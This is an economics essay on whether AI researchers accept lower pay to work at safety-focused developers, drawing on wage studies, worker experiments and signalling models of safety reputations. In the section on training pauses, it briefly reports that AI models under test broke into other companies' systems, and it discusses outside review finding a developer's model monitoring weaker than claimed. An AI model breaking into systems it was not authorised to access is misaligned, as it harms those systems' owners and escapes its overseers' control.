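Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, assume that scientists value creative control and ask when giving it to them is worth the lost direction. In their model, a scientist could earn R outside research. Working on an approach she dislikes costs her the equivalent of z dollars. There is a probability q that the approach she prefers is also the commercially useful one. A university lets her choose and pays her R. A company makes her take the useful approach in every case, so it has to pay her

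R + (1 − q) × z

The useful approach has a probability p of success, and success is worth V. Taking control adds (1 − q) × pV to what the company can expect to earn, and it adds (1 − q) × z to wages. Control is therefore worth its cost when

pV > z

If z is $100,000 and p is 10%, the company should take control once success is worth more than $1 million.

This explains why early research suits universities and late research suits companies. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, having everyone work on the right task matters far more than salaries. At the first stage, the other nine may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, so success is worth about $10 million. If scientists cost $200,000 a year when told what to work on and $100,000 when free to choose, it may be better to let them choose.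 Taking control too early can also reduce the chance of success, because a company facing the higher wage hires fewer people. In one numerical example, an eight-stage project does best if its first three stages take place in a university. Moving it to a company after the first stage cuts its chance of success from 7.8% to 4.4%.

A company can't hire scientists at the university wage just by promising them freedom, because once they arrive it can buy laboratory equipment that only suits the work it wants. Scientists expect this and ask for the higher wage from the start. Aghion and colleagues think universities' promises of freedom are more believable, probably because universities are non-profit and their administrators gain little from directing research.

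Aghion and colleagues also think Stern's method may understate what freedom is worth to an employer, because it covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists might refuse to give up control at any salary. Only an employer that offers freedom could hire them, but the method would miss this advantage because they would never appear in the data with a company's offer.

Some of an AI developer's research is closer to a product than the rest. By the same reasoning, the developer should direct the people finishing its next model, even if it has to pay them more, and give more freedom to people whose work may not matter for years. Similarly, if careful practices save a fixed amount on wages, that saving becomes a weaker reason to keep them as the revenue from releasing a model sooner grows.

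### Low pay with other causes

Sauermann and Roach's industry-bound candidates show how strongly people sort themselves by taste. Their earlier paper, *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), likewise found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources. *Career Choices and Earnings Trajectories of Scientists* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) models scientists who differ in ability and taste and choose between universities and companies accordingly. A simple comparison of academic and industrial salaries therefore reflects these differences as well as any pay scientists give up for freedom.

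Biomedical postdocs, who train in an established scientist's laboratory after their doctorate, seem to be an extreme case of accepting less pay to do science. *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (Diethorn and Marschke, 2023) found that from 1995 to 2013 postdocs worked about 10% longer hours than people of the same age with biomedical doctorates in industry, for half the salary. But people also take postdocs for the chance of a tenure-track career. About 90% of new tenure-track biomedical researchers had been postdocs, though fewer than 20% of people who got their doctorates in 2005 had a tenure-track research post by 2015.

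People who had done a postdoc later earned about 12% less on average than those who had not. The gap in industry was 16% and lasted for up to 15 years after the doctorate. Diethorn and Marschke used data on each person's tasks and found no evidence that more enjoyable work explained the gap in industry. They attribute it to a mismatch of skills. Three-quarters of postdocs had mainly done basic research, but only 10% of those who went into industry still did. Former postdocs whose later work matched their training did not earn less, and those in academic research jobs off the tenure track earned 16% more.

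*Impact of Ph.D. training*, based on a national survey in Japan, reports that among people with doctorates who worked outside academia, those who had originally wanted academic careers earned less. They might have chosen lower-paid jobs that felt more like research, or they might have lacked the skills for better-paid ones. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who moves to a product team might earn less than her new colleagues because she spent years learning things the team doesn't need, not because she gave up pay for her principles.

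AI researchers have cared about openness too. 9to5Mac (2015) reported complaints from academics that Apple's secrecy was holding back its AI work and deterring the best people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said that very strong researchers did not want to work in a closed environment. BGR's *How Apple's Obsession With Secrecy Hurts Its Software* reports a similar view from Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning centre at Berkeley. He said that top students choosing a job cared most about being able to publish and stay part of the scientific community. Both men were academics, and researchers who were happy to join Apple might have disagreed.

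Apple relented the following year, when its director of AI research announced that it would start publishing some of its work to attract and keep researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). None of this shows what Apple paid for its secrecy, but it does suggest that a rich company can find it easier to change an unpopular policy than to outbid other employers for researchers who dislike it.

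### A taste for science and a taste for safety

A scientist who accepts less pay so that she can publish benefits personally, because she enjoys the work and builds a reputation that she can take to her next employer. When an AI developer is careful, however, most of the benefit goes to people who don't work there, and a researcher gets her share of it even if she works elsewhere.

A researcher who would give $100,000 a year to have a developer hold back dangerous models would not necessarily take a $100,000 pay cut to work there. If the developer will be just as careful without her, she can take a rival's higher salary and still get the same safety benefit. The most she would give up in pay depends only on what changes when she joins. She may want to contribute to careful work, or to avoid helping a company she thinks is reckless. These motives can be strong, but they are different from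 her concern about AI, so a survey that measures that concern could badly overstate the wage discount.

A researcher's choice of employer matters more if she is one of the few people who could change which company leads. Joining the careful developer then makes the world safer by an amount she might notice, which gives her a reason to accept lower pay. But several developers will be bidding for her, so she may not have to accept it.

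Some evidence suggests that the two tastes overlap. Sauermann and Roach found that people who wanted to contribute to society asked for more money to give up publishing, so even the taste for science is not entirely about personal reward. Stern saw his result as evidence that a professional ethic can affect wages. He asked whether doctors similarly accept less pay from health insurers that put fewer limits on treatment, and whether lawyers accept less from firms that do free work for poor clients, but he left both questions for others to study. The medical and legal cases are closer to AI safety than publishing is, because patients and clients get most of the benefit.

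The link with ability may not carry over to safety. Able scientists gain more from publishing because credit goes to whoever is first. Caution brings no similar reward, so there is less reason to expect the best AI researchers to value it most. They might value it more because their work is more dangerous, or less because restrictions slow them down. Some may even want extra pay to accept safety reviews, which they could see as a burden, as some scientists see writing papers.

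Open science can make a company more productive, and if some of the extra profit goes into pay, it hides part of the wage discount. With safety, profit-sharing could instead produce what looks like a wage discount, because safety often reduces revenue. If a careful developer earns $60,000 less per researcher and a third of that loss comes out of pay, its salaries will be $20,000 lower even if nobody there cares about safety. Researchers with good offers elsewhere would not accept this, but those with fewer choices might.

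### When caution requires secrecy

Publishing a method can help other people build dangerous systems, so a careful developer may restrict what its researchers publish. It may also tell them to drop a project they like. It would then be offering a commitment to safety but limiting research freedom, and many researchers value both.

If a researcher's best outside offer is $1 million a year from a rival that lets her publish, and she places the median value on publishing, she would want $180,000 more to give it up. If she would also accept $100,000 less to work for a careful employer, a careful but secretive developer would still have to pay her $80,000 more than the rival. The 18% premium behind this example comes from doctoral candidates considering their first jobs, and could be quite different for someone earning $1 million. Even so, a developer may save nothing on a researcher who would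 accept less pay to work somewhere careful, if it also stops her publishing.

The developer could look for researchers who care about safety and don't mind secrecy. If 30% of candidates would take a pay cut for safety, 24% put no value on publishing, and the two preferences are unrelated, only about 7% fit both. The true share may be smaller, because people who want to contribute to society tend to value publishing more, and many of them probably worry about AI. But someone who thinks publication is dangerous may see limits on it as part of the employer's caution and ask for no extra pay to accept them.

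Restrictions on publishing also affect some staff more than others. A developer can keep its training methods secret and still publish its safety research, because the world benefits when rivals copy that research. Its safety researchers would then have both a mission they believe in and the freedom to publish, while the people who train its models would have to be paid more to accept secrecy unless they agreed with the reasons for it. Secrecy puts a careful developer at a disadvantage in hiring only if its rivals are more open. If they all keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, it can do the same for safety reasons without paying more than they do.

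## Workers who accept less pay for a social purpose

An AI developer's caution mainly benefits outsiders, so workers at charities, green companies and other employers with a social purpose may be a closer comparison than scientists who want to publish. Economists call workers "motivated" if they get satisfaction from their employer's purpose as well as from their pay. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) modelled how such workers and their employers find each other, and how this affects pay and effort.

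### Purpose as a substitute for a bonus

In the model, one employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the worker's effort, e, and effort costs her the equivalent of e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a low fixed wage and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. If the worker believes in the project's purpose, success is also worth θ to her, on top of the bonus. She therefore chooses

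e = b + θ

A dollar's worth of purpose motivates her exactly as much as a dollar of bonus. If she has no good alternative job, the employer does best by setting

b = (π − θ)/2

or by paying no bonus at all if θ is larger than π.

For an example, measure money in millions of dollars, set the fixed wage at zero and let success be worth $600,000 to the employer.

| Value of success to the worker | Bonus | Chance of success | Expected pay | Employer's expected profit |
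|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 40% | $80,000 | $160,000 |

The employer gains $70,000 by hiring the motivated worker. Her extra effort accounts for $60,000 of this and lower pay for only $10,000.

The result changes when the motivated worker has other offers. Suppose ordinary companies, for which success is also worth $600,000, compete for staff until they make no profit. They then offer the whole $600,000 as a bonus for success, and their workers succeed 60% of the time. The employer with a social purpose can match that offer with a bonus of $400,000, because the worker values the purpose of a success at $200,000. She works as hard as she would elsewhere, but her expected pay is $240,000 instead of $360,000, so the employer's only advantage is lower pay. An AI researcher with several offers is in roughly this position. Most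 participants in economists' experiments on social purpose had far fewer alternatives, so their extra effort may be a poor guide to hers.

Besley and Ghatak then add employers with different purposes. A worker's θ is highest at an employer whose purpose she shares, and a well-matched pair produces more in total than a badly matched one. Workers therefore change jobs until their purpose matches their employer's. If schools can choose their own curriculum, for example, teachers move to the schools whose approach they like, and every school gets more effort. Researchers who worry about AI also disagree about what a careful company should do, so they could sort themselves among developers in a similar way.

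An employer with motivated staff can reduce its own profit by making changes they dislike. Suppose the employer in the table could make success worth $50,000 more to itself but $80,000 less to the worker. Its expected profit would fall from $160,000 to about $148,000. Besley and Ghatak use this effect to explain why public bureaucracies resist reforms that look worthwhile in their accounts. Likewise, if an AI developer relaxed its safety policies, staff who joined because it was careful would put in less effort, or it would have to pay them more.

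Besley and Ghatak cite studies of hospitals that fit the model. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profits do. As competition between American hospitals increased, non-profits began to tie managers' pay more closely to financial results, as the model predicts will happen when ordinary employers become more attractive.

### What the model takes for granted

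Besley and Ghatak assume that workers and employers can observe each other's purpose perfectly, so workers can't fake concern to get a job and employers can't fake it to pay lower wages. They also assume that all workers are equally able and that each purpose is shared by equal numbers of workers and employers. Employers with the same purpose therefore never have to bid against each other for workers, whereas two careful AI developers would for a scarce researcher.

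Besley and Ghatak's model treats the worker's motivation as fixed, so it excludes crowding out, the possibility that offering money for an act weakens the moral reasons for doing it.

They also assume that the employer keeps whatever is left after paying the worker, and that her satisfaction doesn't depend on who gets the profit. A charity and a profit-making company with the same purpose could then hire her on the same terms. They mention The Body Shop, a cosmetics chain that opposed animal testing, as a company whose purpose may attract staff. But they accept that legal form matters if an employer can't commit to its purpose in a contract. An owner who can profit by abandoning the purpose later will find it harder to recruit motivated people, which is one reason to choose non-profit status or appoint trustees to protect the purpose.

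Workers seem to care about an employer's motives. Cassar and Meier, in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, studied incentives such as a company's promise to give to charity when staff perform well. They found that these incentives can backfire if workers think the company is using them to increase its profit. A developer that promoted its safety work mainly to save on wages would run the same risk.

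### Evidence from pay records

In 1996, the economist Robert Frank published early evidence on pay and the moral standing of jobs, using graduates of Cornell University. As Nyborg and Zhang (2011) describe in *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?*, recent graduates reported their salary, type of job and employer, which Frank matched to university records of their courses and grades. A separate group of students rated the employers and occupations for social responsibility. Among graduates of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those in jobs rated less responsible earned substantially more. The pay gap was about the same for men and women, but women were much more likely to work for responsible employers.

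This is evidence of lower pay, and Cornell graduates resemble AI researchers more than most workers do. But grades measure only part of what employers pay for. A graduate who is ambitious or good at negotiating may take a job at a bank for reasons unrelated to morals.

Benedict and McClough (2006) used a 1998 salary survey of American business economists and had college students rank sectors by how morally satisfying the work seemed. After correcting statistically for how people choose sectors, they found that economists in for-profit companies earned almost 150% more than those in non-profits. If purpose explained all of the difference, the non-profit economists would be giving up about 60% of what they could earn in a for-profit company. Differences between the jobs or employers, or the correction itself, probably explain much of the gap.

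Burbano (2016) reports in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* that comparisons of non-profit and for-profit pay have given mixed results. She thinks this is probably because the two kinds of employer attract different people. If less productive workers tend to choose non-profits, pay there will be lower even if nobody accepts less for the sake of the social purpose, and the apparent discount should shrink as researchers compare workers of similar productivity.

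Nyborg and Zhang's own results show this shrinkage. They studied corporate social responsibility, meaning costly efforts by a company to benefit society beyond what the law requires. Universum, a Sweden-based firm that advises employers on recruitment, had asked Norwegian students and young professionals to choose up to five companies they would most like to work for and tick the qualities they associated with each. A company's score was the share of people choosing it who ticked social responsibility. Nyborg and Zhang matched these scores to official 2007 pay records for about 109,000 full-time employees.

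After adjusting for age, education, family and region, men's pay would be about 34% lower at a company with a perfect score than at one with a score of zero. Adjusting for industry cut the gap to 21%, and adjusting for the company's other reputations cut it to 17%. For women it was only about 6%. These figures exaggerate the differences between real companies, since none had a perfect score. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between the employers in the data, goes with about 3% less pay for men.

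Even the 17% may partly reflect other differences between companies with good reputations and the rest. By the same method, men earned about 38% less at a company with a perfect reputation for gender equality than at one with none. Men are unlikely to give up twice as much pay for gender equality as for social responsibility in general, so these companies probably differ in ways not captured in the data. Nyborg and Zhang also had no scores for unpopular companies, because respondents described only the employers they most wanted to join.

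Some of the Universum respondents had reported their pay and whether they thought their current employer was socially responsible. Nyborg and Zhang did a preliminary analysis of about 6,400 of them, who had studied subjects such as engineering, computing, business and law, and found no clear relationship between pay and perceived responsibility. This group resembles AI researchers more than the 109,000 do, but it is much smaller and its members were at the start of their careers.

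The largest recent project of this kind uses Swedish records. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, scored economic activities by their effect on the environment and found that pay was about 10% lower in companies in more sustainable sectors. The gap was larger for highly skilled workers. Clark (2023), in *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms*, reports that people in greener companies earn 9% to 15% less than people doing the same job in less green ones, and that the gap has grown since 2001. Krueger suggested to her that it grew because people have come to care more about the environment. Rising profits in oil and mining, if shared with staff, could also have widened the gap.

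A 2024 version of the study, summarised by the HKU Jockey Club Enterprise Sustainability Global Research Institute, also followed people who changed jobs. Those who moved to a more sustainable company took an average pay cut of 5.6%. Following the same people reduces ability bias, but it doesn't show what they could have earned elsewhere at the time. People who would have refused a pay cut are also less likely to have moved. In the current version, Krueger and colleagues report further tests suggesting that better work-life balance or career prospects are unlikely to explain the gap.

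In contrast, Godøy and Isaksen (2025), in *A green wage premium?*, used administrative records and found that green companies paid more on average, after allowing for how workers sort themselves between companies. They attribute this to innovative, high-revenue companies sharing profits with staff. The premium was larger for people without a college education. Perhaps graduates at these companies accept a smaller premium because they value the work, or perhaps the companies have less need to pay them extra.

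Both results could be right, because the studies define "green" differently and profit-sharing can hide a wage discount. Profit-sharing may also explain part of the Swedish gap, if the less green companies are more profitable.

### What workers ask for in experiments

Burbano avoided these problems by choosing at random which workers heard about an employer's social responsibility. Her first experiment was on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very short tasks for small payments. She posed as a company and told some workers about its donations to charity. She then asked every worker for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. The computer picked a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the job. Overstating their minimum could therefore lose them the work but couldn't raise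 their pay.

Burbano analysed answers from 434 workers. Those who heard about charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11% less than the 15.8 cents requested by those who heard nothing about it. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

Workers with perfect approval ratings from earlier employers reacted more strongly to the message about charity. They asked for about 7 cents more than other workers when they got no message, and gave up most of that premium when they got one. If the best AI researchers behaved the same way, a careful developer would save the most on its most expensive researchers. But only about 23 workers with perfect ratings got no message, so the size of their premium is uncertain.

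Workers may have asked for less because they expected to be treated well, rather than out of altruism. Burbano surveyed those who had seen the message, and the ones who took it as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for almost 4 cents less than the others. Once she allowed for this, there was no clear sign that workers who said the donations made them feel good asked for less. Workers on an anonymous website have good reason to value an employer that will pay as promised, but a researcher choosing between well-known AI developers needs that reassurance much less.

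In her second experiment, Burbano worked with a start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a freelance website where typical jobs were worth hundreds of dollars. Some applicants read that the start-up wanted to benefit the community and the environment. Of the 79 people who submitted bids, those who had read this message bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest.

A few very high bids account for part of the difference. Without the most extreme bids, and after adjusting for sex and experience, the difference was between $28 and $33. The discount was about 28% in an analysis of percentage differences, which gives less weight to high bids. By chance, 46% of the applicants who saw no message lived in the United States, compared with 26% of those who saw one, but the difference in bids remained large after adjusting for location. The message also promised excellent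 service to customers, so social purpose may not account for the whole effect.

Both experiments measure lower pay directly, but the workers had little bargaining power. On Elance, dozens of people competed for each job, and a low bid improved their chances. AI researchers with scarce skills don't face that pressure to accept less.

Burbano preferred real jobs to surveys because earlier research had shown that people don't always do what they say they would, particularly when asked about helping others. In earlier surveys, people had said they were willing to give up some future pay for a responsible employer. Such answers may be less reliable than those about remote work, because people can sound generous in a survey without giving anything up.

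### More applicants and harder work

Hedblom, Hickman and List started a real data company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) and advertised temporary work in 12 American cities. They emailed details to 1,103 people who had expressed interest, randomly varying whether the email offered $11 or $15 an hour and whether it mentioned that the company served some charities at cost.

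| Hourly pay | Applied without the message | Applied with the message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The message raised applications by about 8 percentage points, roughly three-quarters as much as the extra $4 an hour did. The company attracted nearly as many applicants at $11 with the message as at $15 without it. If applications rise steadily with pay between those two levels, an offer of about $12 with the message would have attracted as many applicants as $15 without it, a discount of 20%. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percentage points, so the discount could be much smaller or larger.

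Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants to record details from street photographs for up to ten days. Those who had applied after reading about the charity work took about 15% less time per photograph and were slightly more accurate. On alternate days, the company also told all its staff that they were working for a charitable client. On those days, they took 24% less time per photograph and 42% less time between photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

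Hedblom and colleagues calculate that better recruits cut the cost of each unit of work by about a quarter. A company with 411 such workers could therefore recover $1 million a year spent on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker, without cutting anyone's pay. These workers were semi-skilled and did simple, temporary jobs. Under the model, purpose might raise their effort more than an AI researcher's, because a researcher who already works long hours on problems she finds absorbing has less room to speed up.

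Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, also found that online workers who read about their employer's charitable giving were more willing to do extra work, especially those who cared most about helping others. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, reports laboratory evidence that socially responsible groups can be more productive because they attract cooperative people, who then encourage each other. That effect seems more relevant than faster data entry to a research team, where people depend on one another's work.

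The same sort of message can also make people behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the company introduced social responsibility. Further tests suggested that the cause was moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. In Hedblom and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, workers became faster without becoming careless. List worked on both experiments, so a difference in general approach probably doesn't explain the different results. Effort seems to depend on details of the job and the message, so an AI developer can't count on a social purpose to increase it.

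In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) worked with Brazil's largest job platform to study environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Job seekers rated invented job postings on a seven-point scale, according to Colonnelli's summary. They had reason to answer honestly, because the platform would send them real postings that matched their ratings. On average they preferred companies with ESG practices, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people.

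The ratings show which employers would attract more interest, but not that anyone accepted a lower salary. Colonnelli and colleagues combined them with official employment records to simulate the whole labour market. They estimated that ESG moves workers towards productive companies that are short of staff, which raises output and wages. Chicago Booth Review's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies* reports that skilled workers got an outsized share of the gains, and that ESG widened the difference in pay by up to 4%. So even if skilled workers care most about an employer's purpose, they don't necessarily end up with lower pay.

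*ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, a follow-up by Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, found that social groups differed more over ESG than over any other job feature tested. Women liked working from home more than men did, but opinions on the other features hardly varied between groups. An average discount for social purpose is therefore likely to hide large differences between people, some of whom will dislike what others value. Rauter, in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, notes that several large American companies have publicly reduced their ESG commitments while others, including Microsoft and Costco, have reaffirmed theirs. This split could sort workers between employers much as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts.

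### The range of plausible discounts

For ordinary long-term jobs, a reasonable range for the discount is 0% to 15%, and 5% to 10% seems most likely. The upper end comes from the Swedish comparisons of people doing the same job, which may still reflect differences between employers. The 5.6% pay cut among people who changed jobs is probably the best single estimate. The range includes zero because Nyborg and Zhang found no clear link among young professionals and Godøy and Isaksen found a premium.

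The experiments support higher figures, between 11% and 44%, and are better at showing cause and effect. But the average worker on Mechanical Turk gave up less than two cents, and nobody in these experiments had to accept a lower salary year after year or turn down a well-paid career. Stern's 25% for research freedom is also above the range, but the scientists he studied got most of the benefit themselves.

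An elite researcher's discount could be larger because she can afford it. After the first few hundred thousand dollars, more money may add little to her life, while the purpose of her work matters as much as ever. If someone would give up $10,000 of a $100,000 salary to work for a careful employer, and her best outside offer rises to $1 million, how much more she would give up depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her.

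| If the value she places on money... | Pay she would give up at $1 million |
|---|---|
| does not fall as she gets richer | $10,000, or 1% |
| falls in proportion to income (satisfaction = log of income) | $100,000, or 10% |
| falls faster (satisfaction = −1/income) | $526,000, or 53% |

The studies give some reason to doubt the 1% figure. Krueger and colleagues found a larger percentage gap for skilled workers, and in Nyborg and Zhang's data the gap was slightly larger for men with higher education than for men in general. However, those workers earned ordinary professional salaries, and the table shows that their wage gaps are weak evidence about someone earning ten times as much.

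Her discount could also be smaller, because more money is at stake. Accepting 10% less than $1 million a year would cost her $400,000 over four years. She could instead join the rival and give that money to an AI safety organisation. Besley and Ghatak argue that donating is a poor substitute for doing the work, partly because a donor can't be sure how an organisation will use the money and partly because people value taking part. But a pay cut is also a kind of donation to the developer, which might spend it on safety, a larger commercial model or returns to shareholders. A researcher who cares mainly about results may prefer to choose the recipient herself.

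Competition among employers for her may matter more than either consideration. The ranges here are for pay given up by people who can't easily make employers bid against each other, and an offer from a second safety-focused developer could eliminate her discount.

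## Whether researchers believe a developer's reputation for safety

A researcher will accept less pay from a careful developer only if she believes it is careful. Its reputation for safety is that belief, and the company's conduct can confirm or destroy it. Suppose she would give up v dollars a year to work for a developer she knew to be careful instead of one she knew to be careless. If she thinks there is a probability q that one company is careful and a probability r that its rival is, she will give up about

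v × (q − r)

If v is $100,000, q is 50% and r is 30%, that comes to $20,000. The table shows the effect of three successive events at the first company while her opinion of the rival stays the same. The probabilities are invented.

| What the company does | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Her new q | Pay she would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety policy | 100% | 90% | 53% | $23,000 |
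| Delays a profitable release | 60% | 10% | 87% | $57,000 |
| Withdraws a safety promise | 20% | 60% | 69% | $39,000 |

A published safety policy barely changes a researcher's view of a developer, because almost any company would publish one. Her view changes a lot if the developer delays a release for safety reasons, since few careless companies would accept the loss.

### Cheap statements and costly signals

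Economists call an action a costly signal if it is too expensive for someone who only wants to look good. Let L be the profit a company loses through a safety practice, H what the resulting reputation is worth to it, and m what a careful company would pay to avoid the harm itself. A careless company puts no value on avoiding the harm. Only the careful company will adopt the practice if

L − m < H < L

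Suppose a delay costs $500 million, the reputation is worth $200 million and a careful company would pay $400 million to avoid the harm. Only the careful company would delay. If the delay cost only $100 million, a careless company would delay too, and researchers would learn nothing about which company was careful.

The wage saving from a reputation for safety can never pay for the whole sacrifice a developer makes to earn that reputation. A sacrifice convinces researchers only if it costs more than the reputation is worth, and the wage saving is part of that worth. If the saving covered the full cost, careless companies would make the same sacrifice to get cheaper staff.

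Openness to inspection can avoid this limit, because a careless company could lose customers over what an outside evaluator finds, while a careful one has little to lose. The careful company might then save more on wages than the inspection costs it.

Developers can usually make statements about safety without giving anything up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to list its shares. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. A slowdown that binds everyone might suit the leading company, and a favourable response doesn't commit its rivals to anything, so the exchange gave researchers little help in telling the companies apart.

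Researchers inside a company can check more of its safety claims than those outside. Outsiders see its policies, statements, release dates and lawsuits. A job candidate can also question her interviewers and any friends at the company. Only insiders see what happens when a safety team objects to a launch, or whether the team gets the computing power it was promised. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team. The team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarises. The pledge was unusually specific, but a candidate in 2023 had no way to check it.

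### How well four signals work

**Restricted releases.** Anthropic's four-month delay of its Mythos-class models looks like a convincing sacrifice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this and the other decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but he thinks other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, forced Anthropic into several of them. If a careless company would also have waited, for fear of lawsuits or the government, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic cares about safety.

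Pauses in training have been harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, after models under test broke into other companies' systems. Both were reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training one on 28 August.

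Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation the previous month. A company interested only in revenue would probably have agreed to the government's terms, and Anthropic's refusal was public knowledge.

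Anthropic's motives are less clear. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the company's researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal, so it may have held out partly for fear of losing them. A candidate might not mind, since pressure from staff can make a company as careful as its own convictions would, at least until those staff leave. But limits on military use do not show that a company can keep control of its models, so a researcher who worries mainly about control may give those limits little weight.

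**Published risk reports.** Most of what a company writes about its own risks is hard for outsiders to verify. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A job candidate who had read only the public version would have trusted that monitoring too much.

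The review is a better signal than the report because a careless company would have more to fear from the review. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees, as Amodei describes in the second part of his essay. If these evaluators can publish what they find, job candidates will learn some of what only insiders now know.

**Governance rules.** A company gives up little by adopting a rule that it is free to rewrite. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, regardless of what its rivals did. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, included this in a list of nine criticisms, and Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

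Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026, the month it first had its Mythos-class models. It then held those models back for four months, so dropping the rule did not make it careless, though the timing might lead a sceptical candidate to conclude that the promise lasted only until it could become expensive.

Oversight bodies can weaken too. Tech Brew reports that the OpenAI board with the power to dismiss Altman is now full of his allies.

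A company can abandon its own policy more easily than a law, so support for regulation could be a stronger signal. Amodei says Anthropic backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Calvin's list includes a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

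### What Amodei asks of new recruits

Amodei has asked recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Fore reports that in 2024 he described a more formal version of this request, in which he asked for a written list of reasons. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have cited a practice, other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure, and that the method works better for a company that leads the field.

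A rival learns from the message exactly why someone turned down its job offer. If each recruit would have brought in $1 million a year more than she cost, losing five over the same practice costs the rival $5 million a year. It should copy the practice if it can do so for less.

If it does, more researchers work under careful conditions, but the first developer saves less on wages, as in the example of 1,000 researchers. Amodei wants the whole industry to change, so he may count this as success. His request is some evidence that he is sincere, since a company interested only in cheap labour would not teach its competitors how to attract the same people. But Anthropic loses less than it seems to, because each message also advertises the company to people at a rival.

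Rivals also have a reason to copy the practice as cheaply as possible, for example by announcing a new team with a small budget. A rival might do just enough that candidates stop mentioning the practice, while still taking less care than the first developer. The first developer would then keep an advantage only in what is hard to imitate, such as a long record or colleagues whom candidates trust.

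Most of the evidence that rivals respond comes from Amodei, who names neither the companies nor the practices. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord on AI recommended similar steps for the industry. But Curi's sources say that executives have also been adapting to political backlash and scrutiny of safety incidents, so hiring may have had little to do with these changes.

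### Departures over safety

People who resign can tell outsiders what they saw, and what they give up by leaving shows how strongly they feel.

Anthropic itself began with such a departure, when seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. According to several former employees in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing harm from AI.

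Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led the superalignment team with Leike, left the same month, and the company disbanded the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence but not ready to handle it, and he suspected that others had left for the same reason. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks. Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 paper on responsible development, left in October 2024 after more than six years.

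Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that the world was in peril. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), he was one of at least four senior people to leave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly within a week, and their exact reasons varied.

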